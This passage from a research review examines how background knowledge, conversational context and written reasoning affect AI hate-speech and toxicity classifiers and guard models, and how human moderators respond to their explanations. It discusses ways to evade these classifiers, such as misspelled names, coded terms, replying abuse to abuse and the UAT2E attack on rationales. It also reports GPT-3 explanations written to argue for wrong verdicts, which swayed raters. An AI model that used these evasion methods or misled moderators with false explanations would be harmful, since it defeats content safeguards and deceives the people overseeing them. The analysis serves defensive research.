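- Reference works and web search: software looks up the names in a post, or the whole post, and adds what it finds.
- A knowledge graph: a database that stores statements as triplets, meaning two things and the relation between them, such as (Charlottesville, hosted, white supremacist rally).
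- A language model: the model writes down what it knows about the background of a post, or what the post implies.
- The conversation: the classifier also receives the comment that a reply answers, or the headline of the article below which it appeared.

A large language model already has much of this knowledge from its training, so the added text may mostly prompt the model to use facts it has rather than give it new ones.

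On ordinary posts, most of the gains from background knowledge have been small or have come with more errors of another kind. Only one of the recent studies, on the conversation around a comment, also used edited texts.

### The "fearless girl" statue

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Covert Toxicity Detection by Retrieving and Generating References*, give the example of a post assuring readers that "that fake fearless girl statue funded by wall street bankers" will stay up. *Fearless Girl* is a bronze statue in New York's financial district that many people see as a symbol of women's empowerment. The post contains no slur or swear word and doesn't mention women.

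When GPT-3.5 was given only the post, it labelled it not hateful. When it was also given web search results that connect the statue with feminism, its answer was unclear. The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 what the post implied, and it answered that the post presents the statue as a marketing ploy by bankers and not as a genuine representation of female empowerment. With this interpretation in the prompt, GPT-3.5 labelled the post hateful, which the researchers treat as the right answer.

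The interpretation adds hardly any facts to the post. It also contains nothing hateful about women, and a feminist could make the same complaint about the statue. It may have changed the verdict by suggesting the post had a hidden meaning, rather than by supplying knowledge that GPT-3.5 lacked.

### Interpretations and search results

Lee and colleagues tested the idea on 4,079 posts from Latent Hatred and 3,930 statements from Hatemoji, a set written to test whether classifiers recognise hate expressed with emojis. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and gave it no labelled examples. The table shows F1 for the hateful texts.

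| Prompt | Latent Hatred | Hatemoji |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.593 | 0.873 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.572 | 0.845 |
| Interpretation first, then verdict | 0.615 | 0.875 |

About 34 per cent of the Latent Hatred posts are hateful, so a program that flagged every post would have an F1 of 0.51. All three prompts scored only slightly higher. Lee and colleagues counted every answer other than "yes" as "not hateful", and GPT-3.5 sometimes gave unclear answers in difficult cases. An interpretation could therefore have raised F1 partly by reducing the number of unclear answers.

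Interpretations raised F1 on Hatemoji by only 0.002. Lee and colleagues attribute this to most of its statements being openly hateful, even if an emoji hides part of the meaning. Hatemoji's statements are the closest in the study to disguised abuse, but a single F1 for the whole set doesn't show whether interpretations helped when an emoji hid part of the meaning.

For the web search, the researchers used the whole post as the query and gave GPT-3.5 the descriptions of the top five results. On Latent Hatred, interpretations beat search results by 2.1 per cent, so the search results raised F1 by less than 0.01. Asking about a particular feature, such as irony or black humour, produced the most useful interpretations. Asking about sentiment worked poorly, perhaps because implicit hate often doesn't sound negative.

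Interpretations also helped classifiers trained on Latent Hatred. F1 rose from 0.683 to 0.709 for BERT and from 0.733 to 0.742 for the larger RoBERTa. GPT-3.5's text could have given these models new knowledge. But even BERT without interpretations did better than GPT-3.5 with them.

Lee and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's interpretations with the statements of implied meaning that people had written for Latent Hatred. Given the human statements, GPT-3.5 labelled 98 per cent of the posts correctly, with or without seeing the post itself. Given its own interpretations, it labelled 88 per cent correctly with the post and 78 per cent without it. The people who wrote the human statements knew that the posts were hateful, so their statements give away the label, as the target groups in Roy and colleagues' prompts sometimes did.

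This comparison used only hateful posts, because the harmless ones have no human statements. A program that flagged everything would have scored 100 per cent. The figures therefore measure recall and say nothing about false positives, but together with F1 they allow an estimate. If R is recall and F is F1, then

precision = F · R / (2R − F)

If GPT-3.5 also caught 88 per cent of the hateful posts in the full test set, an F1 of 0.615 implies a precision of about 47 per cent. It would then have wrongly flagged about half of the harmless posts. Lee and colleagues checked some of the disagreements by hand and often couldn't decide whether the model or the dataset was right, so some of these false positives may be labelling errors.

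### Background from Wikipedia and from a language model

An earlier system, tested by Lin in 2022, used software to find the people, places and organisations named in a post and add their Wikipedia descriptions. Brook and Markov (2025) report in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* that this raised F1 by 10 points for deciding whether a post was hateful, but lowered it by 11 points for naming the type of hate, such as a threat or a stereotype. ElSherief and colleagues had tried a similar method with ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts and how they relate.

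Brook and Markov suspected that looking up names was the problem. The software may miss a name or link it to the wrong article, and even a correct description may be irrelevant to the point of the post. They instead gave the whole post to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, and prompted it for neutral background on the post's people, events and implied meanings. The prompt left out that the task was to detect hate speech, to avoid hinting at the label.

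A small neural network then classified each post from numerical summaries of the post and its background. The researchers tried four ways of combining the two summaries and repeated the Wikipedia and ConceptNet methods for comparison. The table shows macro F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores. The memes come from a collection in which half are misogynous.

| Background | Latent Hatred, hateful or not | Latent Hatred, type of hate | Memes, misogynous or not |
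|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Wikipedia descriptions | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| ConceptNet | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Gemini's text, added to the end of the post | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Gemini's text, summarised separately | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Gemini's text, merged inside the network | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Post rewritten to include Gemini's text | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| No classifier, Gemini gives the verdict | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.86 |

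Brook and Markov didn't reproduce the large gain from Wikipedia. Gemini's text raised macro F1 on Latent Hatred by at most 3 points, only 1 point more than ConceptNet. How they combined the post and the background mattered at least as much, since the same text lowered the score to 0.71 when they merged it more closely with the post. The background averaged 78 tokens (words or word fragments) and the post only 17, so the background can easily outweigh the post. Keeping separate summaries of the two reduces this problem.

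The gain on memes was twice as large, but asking Gemini to classify the memes directly worked slightly better. The background knowledge may have helped there mainly because it included information Gemini had extracted from the images.

The best method also introduced new errors. In a test set of about 4,300 Latent Hatred posts, it missed 158 hateful posts that the classifier without background had caught, and it flagged 187 harmless posts that the other classifier had passed. One of the missed posts was "Yes kill all Christians". Brook and Markov suggest that a long, factual explanation can make such a post seem descriptive. One of the newly flagged posts warned readers what "becoming a groyper" does to their lives. Groypers are a far-right movement, and Gemini's account of their ideology apparently made the warning look hateful.

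A language model can also supply the wrong background. One meme showed the comedian Bill Cosby, whom many women have accused of drugging and assaulting them, and made a joke about a drink. Gemini identified him as a character from the sitcom *Family Matters* and described the joke as a warning against overindulgence. The classifier then missed the misogyny it had detected without the background.

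### A graph of prejudices

In *Enhancing LLM-based Hatred and Toxicity Detection with Meta-Toxic Knowledge Graph*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected prejudices instead of facts about people and events. Their system, MetaTox, is meant to help language models catch more implicit abuse and raise fewer false alarms about sensitive topics.

To build the graph, they gave Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model, posts that people had labelled toxic and prompted it to explain why each was toxic. Qwen then condensed the posts and explanations into triplets such as (immigrants, ruin, culture), and software merged different names for the same thing, such as "LGBT" and "LGBTQ+". They built a separate graph from each of three datasets, HateXplain, Latent Hatred and ToxicSpans. Five annotators checked 100 triplets from each graph and found 82 to 89 per cent correct.

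A language model first lists the people, groups and things in a new post. Software matches each one to the most similar entry in the graph, finds the shortest paths between these entries, and keeps the triplets on those paths that most resemble the post. A language model then classifies the post with these triplets in its prompt.

In one example, a post expresses doubt that the reader is a "white person of european descent". Without retrieved knowledge, the language model interpreted this as a personal question about someone's background. After MetaTox retrieved a triplet about demeaning people who don't look white, the model identified the insult.

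Zhao and colleagues compared MetaTox with a simpler method that retrieves the two most similar training posts. They report accuracy and false positive rates but not recall. If A is accuracy, FPR the false positive rate and p the share of toxic posts, then

recall = ( A − (1 − p) · (1 − FPR) ) / p

The table shows the results on Latent Hatred in per cent, with the graph built from the same dataset. About 38 per cent of the posts are hateful, so recall for Qwen with the graph is (0.737 − 0.62 · 0.877) / 0.38, or about 51 per cent.

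| Model | Added to the prompt | Accuracy | False positive rate | Recall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | nothing | 66.3 | 48.4 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | similar posts | 66.7 | 43.2 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | triplets from the graph | 73.7 | 12.3 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | nothing | 50.8 | 77.6 | 97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | similar posts | 64.3 | 51.6 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | triplets from the graph | 69.0 | 34.2 | 74 |
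| BERT, trained on the dataset | – | 78.7 | 14.2 | 67 |

MetaTox does produce fewer false positives, as claimed, but it also misses far more hate. With the graph, Qwen missed about half of the hateful posts, compared with a tenth without it. On HateXplain, where about 59 per cent of the posts are abusive, its false positive rate fell from 66.6 to 32.1 per cent, and its recall fell from about 97 to 77 per cent.

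That can still be a good trade. On a site with 100,000 comments, of which 1,000 are toxic, Qwen would wrongly flag about 12,200 harmless comments with the graph instead of 47,900, and it would miss about 400 more toxic ones. But raising the threshold would also reduce false alarms and increase misses, without any added knowledge, so these counts don't show whether the graph also improved the model's judgement. Zhao and colleagues report a measure of how well the scores rank toxic posts above harmless ones across all thresholds. This measure rose from 64.4 to 70.1 for Qwen but only from 63.0 to 63.8 for Llama.

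The prompt's wording may explain part of the shift towards "harmless". It instructs the model to treat a post with the same meaning as a triplet as hateful, and any other post as more likely to be benign. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this instruction without the triplets, but they did find that the choice of triplets matters. Accuracy on HateXplain fell from 73.4 to 70.2 per cent when they left out the step that ranks and filters the triplets.

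A graph built from ToxicSpans worked almost as well on Latent Hatred as the dataset's own graph, with an accuracy of 73.4 per cent. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the knowledge carries over to new data. But the instruction could also account for much of the accuracy, because the graphs shared few triplets. Merging all three removed only about 3 per cent as duplicates.

BERT did better than MetaTox when it was trained and tested on posts from the same dataset. When it was trained on ToxicSpans, its accuracy on Latent Hatred was only 40.4 per cent. MetaTox is therefore most useful for posts from datasets BERT wasn't trained on, though even without the graph, Qwen did much better than BERT on those posts.

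### The comment that a reply answers

"You would say that" can be a joke between friends or a sneer, depending on the comment before it. Brook and Markov list three studies, from 2017 to 2023, in which adding headlines, usernames or earlier comments raised F1 by 2 to 6 points. But other studies found no such gain. When Menini and colleagues (2021) had people relabel a set of tweets after seeing the conversation, the share judged abusive fell from 18 to 10 per cent, yet a classifier that received the conversation did worse than one that didn't. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues had reached similar results in a 2020 paper on whether context matters for detecting toxicity, according to Brook and Markov.

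Those negative results came from older classifiers, which may have been unable to relate two comments to each other. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested current language models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, on 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments. The crowd workers who labelled these comments saw each one alone, but 9,903 replies also have labels from raters who saw the parent comment, the one being replied to.

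Those raters called only 1.2 per cent of the replies toxic, compared with 7.2 per cent for the original raters. The two groups were different people, so the parent may not account for the whole drop, but the drop fits what Menini and colleagues found.

Seeing the parent comment made people more lenient, but it made Haiku stricter. When given the parent comment, Haiku flagged 27.5 per cent of the replies that the original raters had labelled harmless. Yue and Vance don't give the matching figure without the parent, but the rates for all comments (18.8 per cent) and for comments that start a thread (18.5 per cent) suggest it was about 19 per cent.

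Many of Haiku's false alarms involve the word "you". It labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". It flagged 12.1 per cent of harmless comments without a second-person word and 50.9 per cent of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 5.9 and 10.0 per cent, respectively.

This matters to researchers who study whether discussions become more hostile as they go on, because replies deep in a thread address someone more often. With each level of replies, the share of toxic comments falls by 0.12 percentage points according to the human labels but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku. Yue and Vance call such a gap a false rise. Among replies only, it was 1.29 points per level without the parent comment and 1.59 with it. The false rise also grew when Haiku was told that addressing someone is not in itself toxic, and when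 it was allowed to reason at length before answering.

### Editing the pronouns

Yue and Vance tested whether the pronouns themselves caused the errors by using software to change "you" to "they" or "them" in 24,116 comments. The false rise shrank by two thirds for Haiku and by almost three quarters for Sonnet. The comments were given to both models without their parent comments.

The change also made Haiku miss some abuse. In a separate sample of toxic comments that contained "you", Haiku flagged 74.0 per cent before the edit and 65.1 per cent after it, so it missed at least 12 per cent of the comments it had previously caught. Automated attacks have far higher success rates, but they search for wording that the classifier will miss, whereas this software applied one fixed rule to every comment. Nobody checked whether the edited comments were still toxic. Most probably were, since an insult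 usually remains an insult in the third person.

Yue and Vance then repeated the edit with the parent comment visible, changing the pronouns in both comments. In exchanges where both comments had addressed someone, Haiku's false positive rate fell from 36 to 30 per cent for first-level replies and from 50 to 41 per cent for replies at the fifth level or deeper. Showing Haiku whom the reply addressed therefore didn't stop the pronouns from influencing its verdict, and many false alarms remained after the edit. This is direct evidence about edited text, but it concerns knowledge of the conversation, not of the outside world.

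Seeing the parent comment also made Haiku more likely to flag toxic replies to civil comments than toxic replies to toxic ones. With the parent visible, it flagged 73 per cent of the first group and 69 per cent of the second. Without it, Haiku flagged 65 and 68 per cent. The smaller open model Qwen2.5-7B showed a wider gap with the parent visible, flagging 27 and 17 per cent. Someone could perhaps exploit this by posting abuse in reply to other abuse, though Yue and Vance didn't test that as an attack.

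### How an edit could defeat the lookup

Lee and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Brook and Markov all measured performance on unedited posts, so their results don't show whether background knowledge makes a classifier harder to fool. Any answer has to be inferred from how their systems work, which suggests that some edits would be less likely to fool them and others more likely.

Background knowledge should help most when an attacker disguises a word in a way that a language model can decipher. If the language model explains that "idi0ts" means "idiots", a simpler classifier that reads the explanation no longer has to recognise the respelling, and the attacker would have to fool both models. But Yang, Cui and colleagues found that the language models they tested detected disguised Chinese insults less reliably than the originals, so the explanation would probably sometimes be missing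 or wrong.

Looking up names is more fragile. If the tweet about the rally says "Ch4rlottesville", software that links names to Wikipedia may find no article, leaving the classifier without the description. A search engine might correct the spelling, but Lee and colleagues used the whole post as the query, so an attacker could instead change the results by adding a few unrelated words.

In MetaTox, a failed lookup could be worse than no lookup. The software always matches a name to the most similar entry in the graph, even if that entry is about something else. The filter should then discard the irrelevant triplets, which leaves the model with an instruction that the post is more likely to be benign. Misspelling a name would thus help the attacker. Zhao and colleagues' software can merge small differences in spelling, such as capitalisation, but they didn't test it on deliberate misspellings.

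Coded terms pose a different problem, because they are spelt correctly and have an innocent meaning. Suppose the members of a forum agree to call immigrants "dentists", and one writes "There are too many dentists in my street". A web search would return dental practices, the graph would contain no prejudice against dentists, and a language model trained before the term came into use would explain the post as a remark about local health care. Each source would supply accurate information that makes the post look harmless. Once someone had documented the term, a web search could find its coded meaning, but the language model would need new training or access to such a search.

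Added knowledge could also cause new false alarms. A classifier that receives a description of the Charlottesville rally might flag a tourist's remark about the city, as Brook and Markov's classifier flagged the warning about groypers. A fair test would therefore need both hateful posts that disguise such names and harmless posts that mention them.

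## Do the gains survive strict error limits, attacks on the reasons, and human use?

Most of the experiments with reasons and background knowledge scored classifiers by accuracy or F1, with no limit on how many harmless texts they could flag. Websites usually have such a limit, because moderators can review only so many comments and users will accept only so many wrong removals. The more useful measure for a website is therefore how much abuse a classifier catches at a threshold that keeps false alarms low.

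### Reasoning under a limit on false alarms

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, measured recall with the false positive rate held at 1 per cent. They had nine language models label texts as safe or unsafe, once directly and once after writing out their reasoning. A text's score was the probability that the model gave to "unsafe". If τ is the lowest threshold at which at most 1 per cent of the safe texts score above it, then

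recall at 1% = share of unsafe texts that score above τ

The texts were requests to chatbots and chatbots' answers, from eight public collections. "Unsafe" covers dangerous instructions as well as abuse, so the results apply only indirectly to comment moderation. The researchers fine-tuned one of the nine models, a Llama-3-8B, on GuardReasoner, a dataset of about 127,000 labelled examples with written reasoning, and used the other eight unchanged. Three of those eight, QwQ, K2-Think and a distilled DeepSeek-R1, reason by default, so the researchers switched the reasoning off for the comparison.

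The table gives averages in per cent, without reasoning and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 76.9 → 80.6 | 40.0 → 13.8 |
| Llama-3-1B | 54.5 → 65.8 | 21.7 → 3.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0 → 77.7 | 31.8 → 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6 → 78.9 | 33.5 → 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4 → 81.9 | 32.6 → 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5 → 81.8 | 36.1 → 24.1 |
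| QwQ-32B | 80.4 → 80.6 | 31.7 → 8.1 |
| K2-Think | 81.7 → 82.4 | 39.8 → 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 81.9 → 80.2 | 39.9 → 22.3 |

Reasoning lowered recall at the 1 per cent limit for all nine models. Ye and colleagues found that the effect of reasoning varied with model size, but here both small and large models lost recall. The paper's summary says that reasoning improves accuracy, and on these texts it did for seven of the nine models, but the gain was 2.5 points or less for five of those seven.

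Results varied widely between collections. On ToxicChat, a set of user messages to a chatbot, reasoning raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 86.7 to 92.6 per cent but lowered its recall at the 1 per cent limit from 63.0 to 27.3 per cent. On two other collections, the model with reasoning caught at least 89 per cent of the unsafe texts at its ordinary threshold but none at the 1 per cent limit.

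### Confident mistakes

Recall can collapse like this when a model gives wrong answers with very high confidence. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 harmless texts, so a 1 per cent limit allows ten false alarms. If the model, after reasoning, gives 50 of them a score of about 0.99, the threshold has to be even higher to exclude 40 of those, and it will also exclude most of the toxic texts that score about 0.99.

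To see how such scores arise, Chegini and colleagues interrupted the models after each word or word fragment of their reasoning and read the score. For one harmless request, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9 per cent at the start to 99 per cent at the end. The average probability across all the harmless texts that a model ended up flagging rose steadily.

Some of that average rise comes from the method itself, because the researchers included only texts whose final score was high enough to be flagged. The scores of all the texts are better evidence. With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned model's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the verdict was wrong. Without reasoning, more scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and wrong verdicts tended to have less extreme scores.

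Reasoning also corrected many mistakes. Without reasoning, Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. With reasoning, it passed 705 of these and wrongly flagged 63 others, which reduced its false alarms by more than half. Its accuracy still fell, presumably because it missed more unsafe texts. The remaining false alarms were hard to remove by raising the threshold because the model was so confident about them.

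### Ninety correct flags and 1,515 false ones

At its ordinary threshold, the fine-tuned model with reasoning wrongly flagged 15.3 per cent of the safe texts. On a site with 10,000 comments, 100 of them toxic, a classifier with this false positive rate and an assumed recall of 90 per cent would flag 90 toxic comments and about 1,515 harmless ones (9,900 × 0.153). Moderators checking the flagged comments would read about 17 harmless ones for every toxic one.

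In general, if p is the share of toxic comments, R is recall and FPR is the false positive rate, then

precision = p · R / ( p · R + (1 − p) · FPR )

In the example, precision is 5.6 per cent. Catching every toxic comment would raise it only to 6.2 per cent, because nearly all the flags are on the 9,900 harmless comments. A site like this has to reduce the false positive rate before better recall helps much.

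The next table applies the fine-tuned model's measured recall to the same 10,000 comments. This assumes the rates are the same for comments as for the chatbot texts.

| Limit on false positive rate | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments caught with reasoning | Toxic comments caught without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| 1% | 99 | 14 | 40 |
| 3% | 297 | 32 | 55 |
| 5% | 495 | 46 | 63 |

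At the 1 per cent limit, about 29 per cent of flags are correct when the model doesn't reason and 12 per cent when it does. A high threshold also helps people who disguise abuse, since an edit may only have to lower a score from 0.99 to 0.95 to get a comment through. Chegini and colleagues didn't edit any texts, so their figures don't show how much further an attack would reduce recall.

### Can a model reason and still stay within the limit?

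When the models reasoned, telling them to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90 per cent certain raised recall on ToxicChat at the 1 per cent limit from 21.5 to 40.1 per cent for QwQ and from 35.9 to 55.0 per cent for K2-Think. But the models still did better overall without reasoning.

Chegini and colleagues also averaged each model's scores with and without reasoning. They recommend this mainly because it worked well on a separate task, checking whether an answer agreed with its source. On the safety texts, the five standard models' averaged scores gave recall at the limit that ranged from 3 points below recall without reasoning to 1 point above it, while accuracy improved for four of the five. Averaging therefore avoids most of the damage, but the site has to run the model twice.

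Using a model's stated confidence as the score works less well than using its underlying probabilities. In a test with QwQ, stated confidence gave a recall of 15.5 per cent with reasoning and 10.0 per cent without, while the underlying probabilities gave 16.8 and 30.6 per cent. On several collections, stated confidence gave zero recall at the 1 per cent limit, partly because a model that repeats a few round numbers leaves few possible thresholds.

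*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports a similar gap. At the 1 per cent limit, a guard model that reasons had a recall of 10.1 per cent, compared with 44.8 per cent for LeanGuard, Na's own classifier, which only gives a label. The two models also differ in design, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Na also trained the same small Llama with and without written reasoning, but reports only F1 for that comparison, which was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. The paper calls LeanGuard robust, but this refers to wrong labels in its training data, not to edited text.

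Na had the reasoning guard generate its reasoning several times for each text, and the majority verdict changed for only about 5 per cent of texts. Most of the guard's verdicts therefore seem to be fixed before the reasoning starts. Chegini and colleagues found rising scores, which can be consistent with this because they traced only the minority of texts that a model wrongly flagged.

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found the same problem in a guard that reasons about images as well as text. Because 99.8 per cent of its scores were practically 0 or 1, moving the threshold could hardly change what it flagged. Na suggests sending every text through a fast classifier and using reasoning only for requests whose intent is unclear. Na's image-and-text classifier got 17.2 per cent of all cases wrong, but only 5.5 per cent of the half it was most confident about.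 A site could send the other half to a slower model or a person.

But leaving out the reasoning doesn't guarantee useful scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested Qwen3Guard, a guard model that gives its verdict directly. The model was among the most accurate guards in the comparison, but it also made relatively many mistakes with more than 90 per cent confidence.

### Right verdict, meaningless evidence

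A rationalize-then-predict classifier can show moderators the words on which it based its verdict. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested an attack on this evidence. The attack, UAT2E, adds meaningless words to a text to make the model select the wrong evidence while still reaching the same verdict. Chen and colleagues had added sentences to change the verdict. Counting only wrong verdicts would not detect UAT2E.

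The researchers attacked five models on five datasets: a set of film reviews and all of Chen and colleagues' datasets except SQuAD. None of the datasets involved toxicity. The researchers varied the type of network, the training and the aim of the attack, running 200 tests in all. The attacker had full access to each model.

All five models were vulnerable. They tended to drop words they had correctly selected and choose the added words or punctuation instead. One model made this kind of meaningless selection in 57.0 per cent of the affected beer reviews. In 48.1 per cent of the affected beer reviews, another model selected evidence about something other than the beer's appearance, which it was supposed to judge.

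A model can reach the right verdict from a few commas because training on verdicts alone doesn't reward evidence that makes sense to people. The rationalizer could learn to select a comma when a review is favourable and a full stop when it isn't, and the predictor could learn to infer the verdict from that mark. Researchers call this degeneration. Zhang, Kong and colleagues think their attack exposes this weakness, along with the models' reliance on coincidental associations.

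Models built on BERT agreed more closely with human evidence before the attack than those built on an older kind of network, but generally lost more of that agreement under attack. Training on human rationales didn't protect the models, which still dropped words that people had marked as evidence. Adversarial training to keep one model's verdicts stable did little to protect its evidence, and in one case the attack damaged the evidence more than it had before that training. Words chosen to attack one model also worked on others, though less well, so an attacker might not need access to the model a website uses.

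If a toxicity classifier had the same weakness, it might correctly flag "My neighbours are idiots" but highlight only the full stop. A moderator could reasonably conclude the flag was a mistake and publish the comment. Zhang, Kong and colleagues expect such explanations to make people distrust a model, but they didn't test this with readers.

### An attacker who knows the defence

Researchers often test a new defence with the attack that worked before they added it. This shows whether the old edits still work, but not whether new ones would. An attacker who knows about the defence will look for edits that get around it or exploit it. If the classifier selects evidence before making its decision, or looks up names, the attacker can target that step.

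Suppose an attack succeeds on 80 per cent of toxic comments before a site adds a defence and on 20 per cent afterwards, but an attacker who takes the defence into account succeeds on 70 per cent. The real improvement is then 10 points, not 60. The 10-point figure is the relevant one for a site whose users can keep trying, because they will eventually find out what works even without being told how the classifier was built.

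Bespalov and colleagues did part of this when they reran ToxicTrap on their retrained classifiers, because the program searched for new edits to fool each one. Reusing the edits that had fooled the original classifiers would probably have made the defence look better.

No known published study has tested a rationale or knowledge defence for toxicity classification against an attacker who knows how the defence works. Research on guard models for chatbots may come closer to such a test, since some of these models combine reasoning with background knowledge.

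### Moderators who see an explanation

An explanation can also be useful without changing the classifier's verdict, if it helps a person make the final decision. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) asked 454 crowd workers to act as moderators and judge the same 30 posts from Social Bias Frames. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten were harmless but looked toxic. To find difficult posts, the researchers started with ones a classifier had got wrong.

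Some participants saw no explanation and some saw only the name of the targeted group. Others saw the name and an explanation of what the post implied about the group or, for harmless posts, why it wasn't toxic. Either GPT-3.5 or two of the researchers wrote these fuller explanations. Participants chose between four responses, from allowing the post to blocking it. The table shows the percentage of times they chose the right one.

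| Explanation | Subtly toxic posts | Harmless posts that look toxic | Easy posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 56.0 | 85.4 | 61.8 |
| Targeted group only | 45.9 | 57.7 | 81.5 | 61.7 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 46.5 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 61.8 |
| Written by the researchers | 51.3 | 63.7 | 84.4 | 66.5 |

The researchers' explanations raised participants' overall accuracy by 4.7 points. GPT-3.5's explanations left it unchanged, because a small gain on subtly toxic posts cancelled out a small loss on harmless ones. Yet 77 per cent of the participants who saw GPT-3.5's explanations said they became more aware of subtle stereotypes as a result, almost the same share as with the researchers' explanations. People's opinions of how useful an explanation is are therefore a poor guide to whether it improves their decisions.

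GPT-3.5 correctly explained only six of the ten subtly toxic posts. One of the other four was a joke that in Alabama a dating site and a family-history site are the same website, which implies that people there marry their relatives. GPT-3.5 explained it as a harmless joke about two unrelated websites. The share of participants who judged the post correctly was 55.4 per cent without an explanation, 39.8 per cent with GPT-3.5's explanation, and 60.0 per cent with the researchers' correct one. GPT-3.5 correctly explained a post that denied a transgender woman's gender, and the share of correct judgements rose from 39.7 to 60.2 per cent.

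These figures can be used to estimate how reliable explanations have to be. If a correct explanation raises accuracy by g points and a wrong one lowers it by w, explanations help on average only if the share of correct ones is greater than

w / (g + w)

For the Alabama joke, g is 4.6 and w is 15.6, so more than 77 per cent of the explanations would have to be correct. This is only an illustration from a single post. The requirement must be lower for some others, because accuracy rose by 2.4 points across the ten subtly toxic posts even though GPT-3.5 was right 60 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was right on 80 per cent of these posts, but the researchers didn't test its explanations on participants.

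The researchers knew the correct labels when they wrote their explanations, which a working classifier would not. Their results therefore show what explanations could achieve if they were always right. Even with these explanations, participants judged only 64.1 per cent of the subtly toxic posts correctly when the four responses are reduced to toxic or not toxic.

Explanations also slowed people's decisions, from a median of 10.6 seconds without one to about 15 seconds with any of the three kinds. Explanations that named only the targeted group added this time without improving overall accuracy. The participants were not professional moderators, who might be faster or harder to mislead.

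### Arguments for the wrong verdict

In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) deliberately produced wrong explanations, unlike the accidental ones in *BIASX*. For each of 100 tweets from HateXplain, they had GPT-3 write one explanation of why it was hateful and another of why it wasn't. They then asked 2,400 people in the United States to rate the tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful), with three people rating each tweet in each condition.

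One tweet, which people had labelled non-hateful, told its readers to ban the Nazis before worrying about the writer's own tweets. Three people who saw no explanation rated it 2, 2 and 4. Three others first read an explanation generated by GPT-3, which classed the tweet as hateful because it played down Nazi ideology. They rated it 4, 1 and 4, so the majority changed from "not hateful" to "hateful".

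The table shows the average change in rating compared with people who saw no explanation. GPT-3 either gave its reasons directly or reasoned step by step.

| Tweets and their average rating without an explanation | Explanation | Direct | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-hateful (3.16) | correct | −0.43 | −0.47 |
| Non-hateful (3.16) | wrong | +0.48 | +0.09 |
| Hateful (3.96) | correct | −0.02 | +0.43 |
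| Hateful (3.96) | wrong | −0.39 | −0.15 |

Wrong direct explanations moved ratings of non-hateful tweets about as far as correct ones did. For hateful tweets, only the wrong ones had an effect. Correct step-by-step explanations clearly changed the ratings, while the effects of wrong ones were small enough to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had to construct convoluted arguments for a wrong verdict, and that people noticed. A newer model might produce more convincing arguments for a wrong verdict.

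An explanation could influence people even if they found it weak. They rated the persuasiveness of direct arguments that hateful tweets were harmless at only 2.33 out of 5, but those arguments lowered the tweets' hatefulness ratings by 0.39 points.

According to the paper, GPT-3's explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20 per cent of the tweets. But a tweet counted as misclassified if the majority verdict differed from the majority verdict of people who saw no explanation, whether or not the latter was right. Different people rated the tweets in each condition, so some verdicts would have changed even without the explanations. With only three ratings per tweet, one person could decide the outcome. HateXplain's annotators had also disagreed on half of the tweets, so it isn't always clear which explanation was wrong. The average ratings are stronger evidence than the 20 per cent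 figure.

A moderation system wouldn't normally generate arguments against its own verdict the way GPT-3 did here. But if an edit causes the classifier to misjudge a post, an explanation of the verdict will support the wrong decision, and the moderator who should catch the mistake may accept it. Neither study tested this, because neither used edited posts.

Showing people both arguments side by side left the average ratings almost unchanged. With step-by-step arguments, fewer verdicts also changed, and fewer still when the researchers left out 69 of the 300 ratings, from people who hadn't scrolled down to read everything. Together, the two step-by-step arguments averaged 173 words per tweet, which would take more than 40 seconds to read at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute. That is about four times as long as participants in *BIASX* spent on a whole decision without an explanation.
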